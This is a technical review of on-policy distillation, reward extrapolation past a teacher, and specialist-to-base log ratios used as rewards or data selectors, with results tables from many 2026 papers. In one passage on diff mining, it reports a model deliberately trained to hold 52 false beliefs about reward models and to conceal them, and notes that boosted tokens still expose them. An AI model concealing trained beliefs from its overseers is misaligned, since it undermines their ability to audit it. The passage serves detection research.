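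Minimising this KL divergence on the policy's own text is called on-policy distillation. A student model writes an answer, and each token's score is the teacher model's log-probability minus the student's. Training makes high-scoring tokens more likely. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the cancellation by adding and subtracting a reference model's log-probabilities. This shows that on-policy distillation is reinforcement learning on the teacher-to-reference log ratio, with the reward and the KL penalty weighted equally. Any model can serve as the reference, because its log-probabilities cancel.

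When λ is not 1, the reference no longer cancels. The objective becomes

(λ − 1) × (average of φ) − KL(policy ‖ specialist)

At λ = 1.25, for example, the policy imitates the specialist and receives a quarter of φ as a bonus. *GFD-OPD* (2026) describes this as ordinary distillation towards a modified teacher, whose probabilities follow the formula above. It applies this to diffusion models, where each step draws from a bell curve with the same width for the teacher and the reference, so extrapolation shifts the curve's centre without changing its width. A distribution over words has no such constraint, so a large λ can put most of the probability on a word that previously had almost none.

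The results above assume that the penalty keeps the policy near the base model. Many training runs instead penalise drift from the policy's starting model, which may be the specialist. For a penalty of weight β, the best policy is then proportional to π_s × (π_s/π_b)^(1/β), which is the earlier formula with λ = 1 + 1/β. Because this λ is always above 1, a developer who anchors the policy to the specialist is always extrapolating, perhaps without intending to. Even a strong penalty of β = 1 gives λ = 2, where "murmured" follows 60% of the dialogue. A weak penalty such as TCER's 0.001 would put λ near 1,000 if φ were the whole reward, although GRPO's rescaling changes the exact figure.

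Gains over SFT, such as those Zhang and colleagues reported, must therefore come from some extrapolation or from a benefit the policy picks up before it reaches the optimum, because reaching the optimum at λ = 1 cannot produce them.

The identity also predicts what happens without a fixed specialist in the numerator. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the log ratio between its own current probabilities and those of its pretrained base, and uses a teacher to decide which changes to reinforce. One test removed the teacher. The policy was then its own specialist, so the second KL term was zero and training only pushed the model away from its base. The model came to answer every mathematics problem in 5 to 13 tokens and solved none of them. Training on a frozen φ with no penalty would not necessarily collapse in the same way, because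 the second KL term would still lower the reward for text that the specialist would never write.

### Whole texts or single tokens?

The formula gives probabilities for whole texts. To find the best policy's next word, we have to take account of everything that could follow it. Let W be the average of (π_s/π_b)^λ over the base model's continuations from some point in the text. The weight of a next word is then

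π_b × (π_s/π_b)^λ × (W after that word)

At λ = 1, W is always 1 and has no effect. For λ above 1, W is 1 for a finished text and larger wherever the two models' predictions for the rest of the text still differ, which creates an incentive to keep writing. In the fiction example with λ = 1.25, each further line of dialogue multiplies W by 1.056, and ten lines multiply it by 1.73. With λ = 2, ten lines multiply it by about 55.

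Most implementations leave W out. Yang and colleagues follow earlier work on distillation and credit each token only with its own log ratio, ignoring its effect on later tokens. This makes training less noisy and ideally produces a policy that applies the formula separately at each position, as in the table. It also removes this incentive to ramble, though other causes of longer answers remain.

### Extrapolating past a teacher

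Yang and colleagues tested the effect of λ with teachers trained by reinforcement learning rather than SFT. Starting from Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode off, they trained one copy with GRPO on 57,000 difficult mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained another copy on 25,000 programming problems, rewarding only solutions that passed every unit test. The original model then served as both the student and the reference model. It learned from one teacher for 50 updates, with λ set to values between 0.25 and 1.5.

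The mathematics score below is an average over four sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. The programming score is an average over three benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for that domain | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| One student for both domains, λ = 1 | 46.4 | 60.6 |
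| One student for both domains, λ = 1.25 | 47.7 | 62.0 |

The results follow the formula closely. At λ = 1, the student matched its teacher in accuracy and answer length. Below 1, accuracy and length were between those of the original model and the teacher, and rose steadily with λ. At λ = 1.25, the student beat its teacher on all seven benchmarks. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation and the method ExOPD.

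At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and scores could fall. The paper suggests that the student had begun to exploit tokens whose log ratios were too large. Answers also kept getting longer as λ rose, which the paper tentatively attributes to a length bias in implicit rewards. The teachers write longer answers than the original model, so a simpler explanation may be that extrapolation exaggerates this difference along with the others.

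The last two rows of the table are from an experiment where one student learned from both teachers. With λ = 1.25, it outperformed each teacher on every benchmark in that teacher's domain. Fine-tuning on the teachers' solutions did worse, scoring 44.3 in mathematics and 60.8 in programming. ExPO, which extrapolates the models' parameters instead of their probabilities and needs no training, scored 62.6 in programming but only 45.0 in mathematics.

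Yang and colleagues also distilled a 30-billion-parameter teacher into smaller students. Raising λ from 1 to 1.25 increased the average mathematics score from 23.1 to 25.4 for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and from 42.6 to 45.3 for a 4-billion-parameter one. The reference model in these runs was the student before distillation, so the log ratio reflected both what the teacher had learned in training and the general difference between a large model and a small one.

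To separate the two, they used their own 4-billion-parameter teachers with the smaller student, and put the teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning in the denominator. This improved on ordinary ExOPD in both mathematics and programming. It costs more computation, and it requires a checkpoint that the teacher's developer may not have released. φ already has this advantage, because the specialist and the base model differ only by the fine-tuning. (Using the ratio to train a model outside the pair raises further questions, which come later.)

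### Does extrapolation only finish the teacher's training?

Yang and colleagues tested whether the student overtook its teacher only because the teacher's training had stopped too early. They gave the mathematics teacher another 100 updates of reinforcement learning, which raised its average from 46.0 to 46.9, still below the 48.0 that the student had reached in 50 updates.

That seems to favour extrapolation, but a second check, which repeated the distillation with stronger teachers trained for 1,200 updates, is less favourable. In mathematics, the teacher now averaged 51.9 and the student 52.2 at λ = 1.25, so the student's lead shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3, but in programming it grew slightly, from 0.9 to 1.2.

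Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, found something similar with a different method. They trained a teacher on a fixed set of solutions to 1,000 problems, using the cross-entropy loss of Yuan and colleagues. On one competition, the original model scored 56.0 and the teacher scored 61.0. They then started again from the original model and trained it with the log ratio between the teacher and the original as the reward for each token. This second model scored 65.1 after ten updates and 63.8 after sixteen.

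When the current policy replaced the original model in the denominator, the student only matched the teacher, at 61.2 and 61.1. The KL identity predicts this, because the average reward is then −KL(policy ‖ teacher), which approaches zero as the student approaches the teacher. With the frozen original in the denominator, the reward keeps pushing the student in the same direction, so training needs some other limit, such as a cap on the number of updates.

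Chen, Wang and Yan then relaxed the penalty in the teacher's training, and the teacher's score rose to 67.6. Its student reached about the same accuracy with less drift from the original model, but did not surpass it. Chen, Wang and Yan suspect the first teacher had been trained too cautiously.

These results suggest that much of the gain in mathematics comes from moving further in a direction that the teacher's training had not exhausted. For a domain specialist, the natural comparison would be another pass over the fine-tuning data. Another pass can make the specialist memorise its examples, whereas extrapolation exaggerates what it has already learned.

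### How much extrapolation is too much?

Fang, Zhong and colleagues compared λ = 1 with ExOPD in five teacher-student pairs. With teachers from the Qwen3 family, ExOPD raised the average mathematics score by 1.3 to 4.3 points. With a teacher from another family, MiMo-7B, it lowered the score from 50.7 to 44.4. The same MiMo teacher worked well at λ = 1, so the teacher itself was not the problem.

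Part of the drop in performance at high λ may come from the limit on answer length. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reran ExOPD in mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and values of λ up to 2. A larger λ lowered accuracy when they cut answers off at 16,000 tokens, but raised it when the limit was 32,000, because more of the long answers finished. Yang and colleagues also cut answers off at about 16,000 tokens, so unfinished answers could account for some of the loss they saw at λ = 1.5.

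The best value of λ also varies by task. *REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the single-teacher experiments and found that 1.25 was best in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. At 1.25, the programming score was lower than with no extrapolation (61.7 against 62.6), whereas Yang and colleagues had seen a gain, so differences of this size are evidently hard to reproduce.

### REOPD: extrapolating only where student and teacher agree

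Sun and colleagues' own method gives each token a separate λ:

λ for the token = 1 + γ × w

where γ is a budget for the whole batch, between 0 and 1, and w is a weight for the token, also between 0 and 1. Imitation of the teacher continues at full strength everywhere, and only the bonus for going past it varies.

The weight depends on how closely the student and the teacher agree. If x is the teacher's log-probability for the token minus the student's, then

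w = exp(−(e^x − x − 1)/0.007)

When the student and teacher give a token the same probability, w is 1. If the teacher's probability is 10% higher, w is about 0.5, and if it is twice as high, w is practically zero. So extrapolation begins only once the student's probability has nearly reached the teacher's, and it fades again as the student's probability rises above the teacher's.

In the fiction example, with the specialist as teacher and γ = 1, the policy settles at roughly 44.5% "said", 19.7% "replied", 35.5% "murmured" and 0.25% "susurrated". This makes "susurrated" about 22% more common than under the specialist, whereas a fixed λ of 1.25 would make it twice as common. The weight limits the increase to little more than a quarter for any plausible value of φ, so it protects effectively against words with extreme ratios. It also limits useful words in the same way, and "murmured" gains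 only 18%.

The budget γ increases when more of the log ratio is on tokens where the models agree, and decreases when the remaining log ratios are large. By the end of training, γ had risen almost to its maximum and the average λ had reached about 1.8. Applying a λ that high to every token would be risky.

REOPD improves only slightly on ExOPD. In mathematics, it averaged 47.66, compared with 47.47 for a fixed λ of 1.25, which amounts to seven more right answers out of 3,840. It beat the best fixed λ in three of four settings, by 0.03 to 0.42 points, and lost by 0.15 in the fourth. Its main benefit is probably that the developer doesn't have to search for a good λ in each domain.

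Removing the token weights lowered the mathematics average to 43.39. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the weights are the most important component. But without the weights, the method could still raise λ as high as 2 for every token, so too much uniform extrapolation may have caused part of the drop. They also point out that the student and the teacher can agree on a mistake.

### D²-OPD: a hard limit on distance from the teacher

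*D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) limits extrapolation more directly. At each position in a text, it constructs a target distribution for the student whose KL divergence from the teacher is at most a fixed ε. With a single reference model, the target follows the same formula as before, but λ varies by position. Under the default settings, λ can reach 20 where the teacher and the reference nearly agree. Where they differ sharply, a quick search finds the largest λ that keeps the divergence within ε.

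Their reason for the limit is that rare tokens can ruin extrapolation even when the log ratio is accurate on average. Suppose the teacher gives a group of tokens a total probability of 0.001, and the log ratios of those tokens are too high by 6.9 while all the others are correct. The mean squared error, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, is only about 0.05, but with λ = 2 those tokens get half of the target's probability. Fang, Wang and Pei prove that for any fixed λ above 1, this can happen with an arbitrarily small average error if the tokens are rare enough.

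The danger is much smaller for mild extrapolation. At λ = 1.25, the same shift would require an error of about 27.6 in the log ratio, or a factor of a trillion in probability. The proof is therefore more relevant to strong extrapolation than to the settings that Yang and colleagues recommend.

The limit restricts how much probability rare tokens can gain. Let ρ be the teacher's probability for a group of tokens and w the target's. If we ignore the differences within the group and within the rest of the vocabulary, the KL divergence can only get smaller, and what remains is at least w log(1/ρ) − log 2. Since the divergence is at most ε,

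w ≤ (ε + log 2) / log(1/ρ)

This bound approaches zero as ρ does, but very slowly. It is 27% for "susurrated", with ρ = 0.002 and ε = 1, and still 12% for a word with a probability of one in a million. If we apply the method to the fiction example, with the base model as the only reference, the limit allows a λ of about 2.8, at which "murmured" follows about 70% of the dialogue and "susurrated" about 15%. A limit of 1 prevents complete collapse, but it would not keep the prose close to the specialist's.

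Restricting the target to the teacher's 16 most probable tokens at each position may protect better against rare tokens. All other tokens get zero, so a truly rare one gets no boost, whatever its φ.

Fang, Wang and Pei make two more changes. When an earlier checkpoint of the teacher is available, they extrapolate along a combination of two log ratios, which compare the teacher with that checkpoint and with the student's starting point. They also train the student with the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaged under the target, which gives a strong push even to tokens the student almost never writes.

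The table shows average scores on three sets of mathematics competition problems. All three students were pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

| Teacher and student | Distillation, λ = 1 | ExOPD | D²-OPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.6 | 32.1 | 47.2 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.2 | 20.0 | 22.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-30B to Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.9 | 33.8 | 46.3 | 78.4 |

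For each pair, D²-OPD also beat the best of the other methods tested, by between 1.5 and 9.5 points. But none of the students came near its teacher, so extrapolation here helped a weak student move closer to its teacher. These results don't show whether the method can take a student beyond its teacher, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

The evidence for the hard limit is mixed. In the first pair, removing it lowered the score from 47.2 to 43.3, while removing extrapolation lowered it to 34.2. In the third pair, loosening the limit raised the score from 43.2 at ε = 1 to 48.4 at ε = 16, where the limit hardly restricts anything. Each of these numbers comes from a single training run, and Fang, Wang and Pei acknowledge that the right limit varies between settings. Their fixed-λ results in the first pair do support some caution about extrapolating too far, since ExOPD scored 26.1 at λ =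 1, 32.1 at λ = 1.25 and 23.3 at λ = 2.

### Would this work for a specialist trained on examples?

Nobody seems to have tried different values of λ on a specialist fine-tuned on good writing. The successes above are in mathematics and programming, where researchers can check whether an answer is right. Yang and colleagues' teacher models had also learned from checked answers, whereas a writing specialist learns only from examples. At λ = 1.25, the policy would produce more of the good word choices, but also more of the headings and stock phrases that fine-tuning had made more common.

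The theoretical argument for preferring a reinforcement-learning teacher to an SFT teacher relies on DPO's algebra, which makes the teacher's log ratio equal to the true reward. The algebra requires a KL penalty during the teacher's training, and Yang and colleagues set this penalty to zero. The success of extrapolation in their experiments is therefore an empirical finding, and extrapolation might or might not work with an SFT teacher.

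Another risk is that the formula raises errors in the specialist's probabilities to the power λ. If the specialist makes "susurrated" four times as common as it really is in the domain, the word's weight before rescaling is 5.7 times too large at λ = 1.25 and 256 times too large at λ = 4.

The closest evidence comes from Li, Jiang and colleagues, who used SFT to train teachers to make a specific mistake. The task was to score eight items and return a list, but in a fifth of the fine-tuning examples the list stopped after seven. One teacher trained this way stopped early in 19.4% of its answers. The researchers then distilled it into a smaller student that already stopped early 1.3% of the time. The student's rate rose to about 21% at λ = 1, close to the teacher's, and to about 49% at λ = 1.4. Applying the formula to the overall rates gives 43% at λ = 1.4, so the student exceeded its teacher's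 rate by roughly as much as the theory predicts. The reference model was the student's starting point, not the teacher's, but nothing in the formula suggests that φ would affect such a mistake differently.

Students that almost never made the mistake at the start had not picked it up after 42 updates at either value of λ, except in one training run. On average, each update changes a token's raw score in proportion to the probability the student already gives it, so the scores of rare tokens change slowly even when the optimum would make those tokens common. In the fiction example, a policy that starts from the base model writes "murmured" a thousand times as often as "susurrated" and would learn "murmured" correspondingly faster. This only delays the problem. When Li, Jiang and colleagues continued training for 210 updates at λ = 1, three of eight runs with one student came to make the mistake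 as often as the teacher.

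## Does the ratio favour content characteristic of the domain?

Saying that φ favours what is characteristic of a domain can mean several things. One is that domain text scores higher than the base model's text, which is true on average almost by definition. Another is that the domain's vocabulary and ideas score higher than its style and formatting. Studies of fine-tuned models support this only in part, because headings, punctuation and verbal habits often gain as much probability as subject matter does. A third is that good domain writing scores higher than ordinary domain writing, but the evidence for this is thin.

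### Why domain text scores higher on average

We have seen that φ is positive on average for the specialist's own text and negative on average for the base model's. We don't need an experiment to establish this.

Domain text written by people is a slightly different case, because the specialist only approximates it. The average φ of this text is positive whenever the specialist predicts it better than the base model does, which is what fine-tuning is meant to achieve. A developer can check this by measuring how much lower the specialist's loss is than the base model's on domain texts kept out of training.

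High-scoring text must also be rare in the base model's output. The average of exp(φ) over the base model's texts is exactly 1, so at most a fraction e^(−t) of them can have a total φ of t or more. For example, at most about one in a hundred can have a total of 4.6 or more.

These results concern averages and totals, and most individual tokens can still have a negative φ. In the fiction example, the specialist follows about 70% of its lines of dialogue with "said" or "replied", which both have a negative φ. The average is positive only because the positive φ of "murmured" outweighs them.

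*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), from the Qwen Pilot team at Alibaba, found the same pattern in real models. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Entropy and KL divergence were nearly the same on both models' texts. The signed log ratio differed between them, although it was close to zero for most tokens.

However, we can't infer from the source claim what the specialist learned, because the claim would hold even if the specialist had learned only to put two spaces after every full stop.

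### Selecting training data with the same contrast

Researchers used this kind of ratio to choose training data long before anyone used it as a reward. According to *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026), Moore and Lewis proposed in 2010 to rank the texts in a general corpus by the difference between their log-likelihoods under a model trained on the target domain and a model trained on general text.

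*Domain Mixture Design* applies the idea to whole domains. The base model is NanoGPT, a small model with 124 million parameters, and the targets include the larger Gemma-2B. The method averages the log-likelihood difference between target and base over each of 17 domains in the Pile, a large text collection. It then gives a domain more weight in training where the target is further ahead:

weight ∝ original weight × exp(average difference)

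Training NanoGPT with these weights brought it closer to its targets than training with the original weights, although distillation worked better where it was possible. The averaged difference is therefore informative about how two models differ, at least for categories as broad as code or medical papers.

A high φ on some kind of text doesn't prove that the fine-tuning examples contained that kind of text, because training on one domain also changes the likelihood of text from other domains. The exact formula in the derivation corrects for this spillover, but the practical version leaves out the correction because it takes too much compute.

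In *Rho-1* (2024), Lin and colleagues applied the contrast to single tokens. They scored each token by how much higher its log-likelihood was under a reference model, trained on carefully chosen text, than under the model they were training. They then trained only on the highest-scoring tokens. In their mathematical examples, most of the selected tokens were about mathematics.

Data selection works well without separating content from style. Someone adapting a model to legal work probably wants texts that resemble legal writing in every respect. Mistakes also matter less than they do when training a policy, because a selector can only choose among existing texts, while a policy can repeatedly add whatever the ratio rewards to the text it generates.

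### Which tokens gain the most from fine-tuning?

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of what a model had learned from fine-tuning. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text, typically the first 30 positions of 1,000 samples. At each position they listed the 100 tokens whose logits, or raw scores, had risen most, then counted how often each token appeared on these lists. Within a context, ranking tokens by logit increase gives the same order as ranking them by φ, because turning logits into probabilities shifts every token's log ratio by the same amount.

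The table shows some of the tokens that came out near the top for five fine-tuned models.

| What the model learned | Tokens about the subject | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about baking cakes | "Frozen" | "Technique", "professionalism", "Revolutionary" |
| False facts about cakes and Python comments | "Cake", "culinary", "Code" | Fragments of words in capitals |
| 52 false beliefs about AI reward models | "AI", "Kotlin", "chocolate" | Single digits, "for", "in", "to" |
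| A guessing game about the secret word "smile" | "selfies", "photographers" | Dashes joined to common words |
| Reasoning in the manner of DeepSeek-R1 | None reported | "Hmm", "Maybe", "Okay" |

The fine-tune's subject matter clearly does appear in the boosted tokens, even when the web text is unrelated to it. The strongest example is the model trained to hold 52 false beliefs, such as that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. Its developers had also trained it to hide these beliefs, but the boosted tokens still pointed to at least a third of them.

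But the tokens in the other column are just as prominent. The capital letters came from headings in the synthetic training documents. "Professionalism" and "Revolutionary" seem to reflect the promotional tone of the cake documents more than their subject. For the guessing game, about half of the twenty most boosted tokens began with a dash.

In the R1 example, the most boosted tokens of a Llama model trained on R1's reasoning were the musing words with which R1 begins a thought. The model-written plans in TCER's main writing dataset probably contain similar phrases, so if the specialist learned to write such plans, its φ probably ranks these words highly too.

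Boosted tokens can even reflect something that never appears in the training examples. Kocher and colleagues examined a model trained on number sequences generated by another model with a preference for cats. The sequences contained no references to animals, yet "cats", "kitten" and "furry" were among the most boosted tokens. A specialist trained on model-written text may likewise pick up traits of the model that wrote it, and φ would then reward those traits.

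The ratio also depends on what the base model had learned to avoid. When the fine-tuning data included general web text, pornographic tokens often gained probability. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier instruction training may have suppressed such words and that further training on web text made them more likely again. TCER's base model was also a chat model, so part of its φ could come from undoing chat training.

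These lists have two limitations as evidence about φ in training. They rank the whole vocabulary by proportional change, so a token can come near the top but still be too rare for a policy to write. Kocher and colleagues also removed common function words before having a model judge how relevant the tokens were, so the relevance scores leave out words that a reward would still count.

### Medical knowledge or clinical manner?

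Medicine is a good test of the content claim because its vocabulary is easy to recognise. *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring φ by type of word. The specialist was MeLLaMA-13B-chat, whose developers had trained LLaMA-2-13B on a large body of medical text and then on clinical instructions. The base model was the original LLaMA-2-13B.

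In one study, researchers used the log-likelihood ratio between a specialist fine-tune and its base model to adjust the word choices of a newer general model, Qwen3-30B, as it wrote treatment plans for patients recovering from surgery. They then sorted 280 common tokens from the plans into categories by hand and averaged the ratio within each category.

| Average ratio | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
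| Positive | Headers for actions, reporting verbs, hedges, descriptions of a condition | "Monitor", "underwent", "likely", "severe" |
| Near zero | Diagnoses, medical word roots, gynaecological terms | "pneumonia", "neph", "uterus" |
| Negative | Formatting, general word fragments, medical suffixes | Asterisks, brackets, "ism", "otomy" |

The ratio mostly favoured the way clinicians write. Ronaghi and colleagues conclude that it changes how the general model expresses its medical knowledge more than it adds knowledge. This fits the upper limit on φ, which is −log π_b, because if the base model already expects "pneumonia" at some point in a sentence, fine-tuning can't make it much more likely.

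Some of the pattern comes from the choice of models. MeLLaMA-13B-chat had learned to follow instructions and LLaMA-2-13B had not, so headers such as "Start" and "Recommend" may reflect instruction training as much as clinical notes. Formatting scored negative because MeLLaMA-13B-chat evidently assigned lower probability than its base to the asterisks and brackets that Qwen3-30B often uses. The scores would probably be positive with a specialist trained on heavily formatted examples, so they don't show that φ is insensitive to formatting.

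An average near zero can also hide large effects in particular sentences. Two physicians reviewed five of the plans and found several places where the ratio had improved the medical content. For a patient with a forearm graft, it changed the monitoring period from 24–72 hours to 24–48 hours, which is more typical for the procedure. In a caesarean recovery plan, the draft recommended early walking to reduce the risk of infection, and the ratio replaced "infection" with "thromboembolism", which early walking does help to prevent. A word like "infection" can thus have a negative φ in one sentence and a positive φ in another, and the two cancel in the average for its category.

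Two other medical studies report that terminology gains probability. *ADEPT* (2025) presents a method for continuing a model's pretraining on domain text. It measures how far training moved each token up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. After medical training, the tokens that rose furthest were mostly medical terms. This is compatible with the results of Ronaghi and colleagues. They averaged over common tokens, whereas *ADEPT* highlights the largest changes, and a rare term may rise a thousand places while familiar terms hardly move.

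*What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* (2025) tests whether such gains are specific to the training domain. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on data from six medical specialties and measured the log-probabilities of clinical terms before and after. Terms from every specialty rose by similar amounts, whatever the training specialty. They conclude that fine-tuning moved the model towards clinical language in general and did not add new knowledge. Their measure is crude, because it adds the probabilities of a term's tokens when it should multiply them. Still, the result suggests that a cardiology specialist's φ would reward neurological vocabulary almost as much as cardiological vocabulary. The domain-mixture formula predicts this kind of spillover.

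Outside medicine, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), which introduced the technique that Ronaghi and colleagues extended. The contrast between a small Llama 2 chat model and its pretrained version mainly promoted reasoning steps and stylistic phrases, and had less effect on facts.

For fiction, the distinction between content and manner is less clear. "Murmured" is a matter of style, but style is much of what a developer would want a fiction specialist to learn. A base model trained on thousands of novels can already use the vocabulary, so most of what fine-tuning can add is manner. But φ treats every consistent habit alike, whether it is a way of handling dialogue or a blank line between paragraphs.

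### Why habits can score as high as facts

The way SFT works explains much of this. When the next token in an example has probability π under the model, SFT pushes up that token's logit with a force of 1 − π. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the least expected tokens therefore get the strongest pushes, and that they may be unexpected for different reasons. A token may carry a fact that the model didn't know, or it may be one of several equally good synonyms, a formatting convention or a mistake. In each case, a token with probability 0.001 is pushed with a force of 0.999.

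Over many examples, fine-tuning favours consistent features. An arbitrary synonym that gains probability in one example tends to lose it to other synonyms in the next, so its gains largely cancel, while a heading style that appears in every document is reinforced each time. This would explain why fragments of capitalised headings were so prominent among the tokens that Kocher and colleagues found. It also suggests that a dataset with varied layout would give a more useful φ than one where every example follows the same template.

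Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, are more optimistic about unexpected tokens. They argue that a typical domain answer consists mostly of ordinary language and familiar structure, with a few facts, calculations or decisions that the base model would get wrong. They therefore give more weight in fine-tuning to tokens to which the base model assigns low probability. This assumes that the structure is familiar to the base model. If a dataset has an unusual template, the template's tokens get the extra weight too.

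Their method also penalises KL(specialist ‖ base) in the contexts of the domain examples while training the specialist, which could matter for φ. This KL divergence is the average φ over the specialist's choices of next token, so the penalty discourages departures from the base model that don't help the specialist fit the data. They then distil this specialist into a student. In finance, medicine and law, the student kept much of the domain improvement from ordinary fine-tuning and scored 4.8 to 5.0 points higher on general benchmarks. Some of the change that ordinary fine-tuning makes therefore seems unnecessary for the domain task, although distillation on the student's own text may account for part of the benefit. The experiments don't test whether the penalty removes stylistic habits or useful content from φ.

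The evidence on very common words is somewhat more encouraging. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked fine-tuned models to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and found "The" and "A" among the most probable answers. A reward based on log-probability alone would favour such words. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B typically gave words like "the" and "a" less probability than the pretrained model did, and gave more to relevant words. φ would then be negative for many of these common words, which supports the idea that subtracting the base model's log-probability keeps the reward from favouring words just because they are common. However, the shift could also occur because the fine-tuned models answer more directly, which would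 be a change in format.

Word lists can mislead, though, because the same word can matter in one place and not in another. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), also by the Qwen Pilot team, compares Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers. "The" was among the most common words where the base and trained models disagreed, but at the great majority of its appearances they agreed almost completely. Equation fragments and words used in reasoning were also common where the models disagreed, while numerals and operators dominated where they agreed.

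The study also found that reinforcement learning changes far fewer predictions than SFT does. With reinforcement learning, more than 83% or more than 98% of positions showed almost no change, depending on the training method. SFT on the same base model produced many more large changes, spread across the whole answer. An SFT specialist's φ therefore probably combines many small and medium signals, and a text's average may depend heavily on unimportant tokens.

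For the reinforcement-learning models, the few large log ratios did fall on important tokens. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates*, the Qwen Pilot team let the base model write solutions but replaced some of its tokens with the trained model's choices. They needed fewer replacements to match the trained model's accuracy when they chose the tokens by signed log ratio than when they used entropy or KL divergence. However, the trained model had learned from checked answers, so its changes would be expected to concentrate on steps that affect correctness, whereas a specialist gets no comparable feedback from domain examples.

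Even if domain words have the highest φ per token, formatting can still contribute more to a text's total score. Suppose a 500-token answer contains five technical terms with a φ of 2 each and forty line breaks and heading marks with a φ of 0.5 each. The technical terms add 10 to the total, and the formatting adds 20. To test the content claim properly, researchers would have to report each category's contribution to the total as well as its average per token.

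### Does the ratio reward memorised text?

Some of the boosted tokens reflect quirks of the training documents and have little to do with their subject. In the model trained on cakes and Python comments, "Track" and "guard" were among the tokens grouped with coding. Kocher and colleagues trace them to the synthetic documents, which often included tracking numbers and invented product names such as "CodeGuard". Both tokens gained probability even on unrelated web text.

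Whole passages from the fine-tuning data can also raise φ. A membership-inference test tries to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text. Many such tests subtract a reference model's log-probability from that of the model being tested, so that a text doesn't look memorised just because it is easy to predict. If the tested model is the specialist and the reference is its base model, the test statistic is φ for the whole text. A high φ can therefore be a sign that the text is good domain writing or that the specialist saw it during fine-tuning.

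We could separate memorisation from learning about the domain by comparing the fine-tuning examples with similar texts that the specialist never saw. The average φ of a set of texts is the amount by which fine-tuning lowered the loss on them. If the average is 0.6 on the training examples and 0.4 on the unseen texts, about a third of the apparent gain on the training examples comes from memorisation. Wang, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned their writing specialist on only half of each dataset, so they could have run this test, but they don't report doing so.

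The writing experiments probably carry only a modest risk of memorisation. The specialist saw each example once, and the dataset answers added to each group during reinforcement learning came from the half it had not seen. The risk is greater in mathematics, where the specialist saw each example three times.

TCER's gate removes the direct bonus for reciting a memorised passage, but a policy that started such a passage would still be well rewarded for finishing it. Suppose the base model gives each token of the passage a probability of 0.2 and the specialist, having memorised it, gives each one 0.99. The plain φ is 1.60 per token, higher than the φ of "murmured", and the gate cuts this to almost nothing. However, the endogenous reward is −0.01 per token, close to its maximum of zero, so the total TCER reward is also about −0.01. Ordinary sentences from the specialist averaged −0.93 in a study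 by Wang, Hou and colleagues.

### Does better writing score higher?

That study provides the most direct evidence on quality. Wang, Hou and colleagues had the specialist respond to various writing tasks, then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o to pick out the exceptionally good sentences. Each judge chose at least five sentences per text. Gemini 2.5 Pro then combined the choices, preferring sentences that more than one judge picked. The analysis covers 10,000 texts, each with at least five praised sentences.

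They averaged the token rewards in each sentence. For each text with n sentences praised by the judges, they also counted how many of those sentences were among the n highest-scoring.

| Measure | Endogenous reward | TCER |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, praised sentences | −1.11 | −0.80 |
| Average reward, other sentences | −1.08 | −0.93 |
| Praised sentences recovered | 20.7% | 35.8% |

Under the endogenous reward, sentences that the judges praised scored slightly lower than the others, as expected from triviality bias. Under TCER they scored higher. The two rewards differ by three times the gated φ, which therefore averages about 0.10 for praised sentences and 0.05 for the others. So the correction tends to favour sentences that the judges liked. Because the specialist wrote all of the sentences, this result isn't just a restatement of the source claim.

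The paper gives no rate for random choice, so it is harder to say how good a recovery rate of 35.8% is. If judges praised 5 sentences out of 20, random choice would recover 25%, which is better than the endogenous reward but worse than TCER. If they praised 5 out of 14, it would recover 36%, about the same as TCER. If they praised 5 out of 50 in a long text, it would recover only 10%, well below both rewards.

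The study also tests for praise rather than domain content. A sentence can impress a judge without being typical of the domain, and the judges were models whose taste may differ from that of human readers. Each judge had to choose at least five sentences even from a dull text, so "praised" means only that a sentence was judged better than the rest of its text. The study scored the full TCER reward, so the recovery rate for φ alone is unknown.

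Wang, Hou and colleagues print complete scores for two texts, a Chinese commentary on a child's essay about food and an English story about a rude superhero. The judges praised five lines in each text. The table shows how many of those five were among the text's five highest-scoring lines under each measure. The correction is the TCER reward minus the endogenous reward.

| Text | Lines | Endogenous reward | TCER | Correction alone | Expected by chance |
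|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese commentary | 20 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.25 |
| English story | 19 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.32 |

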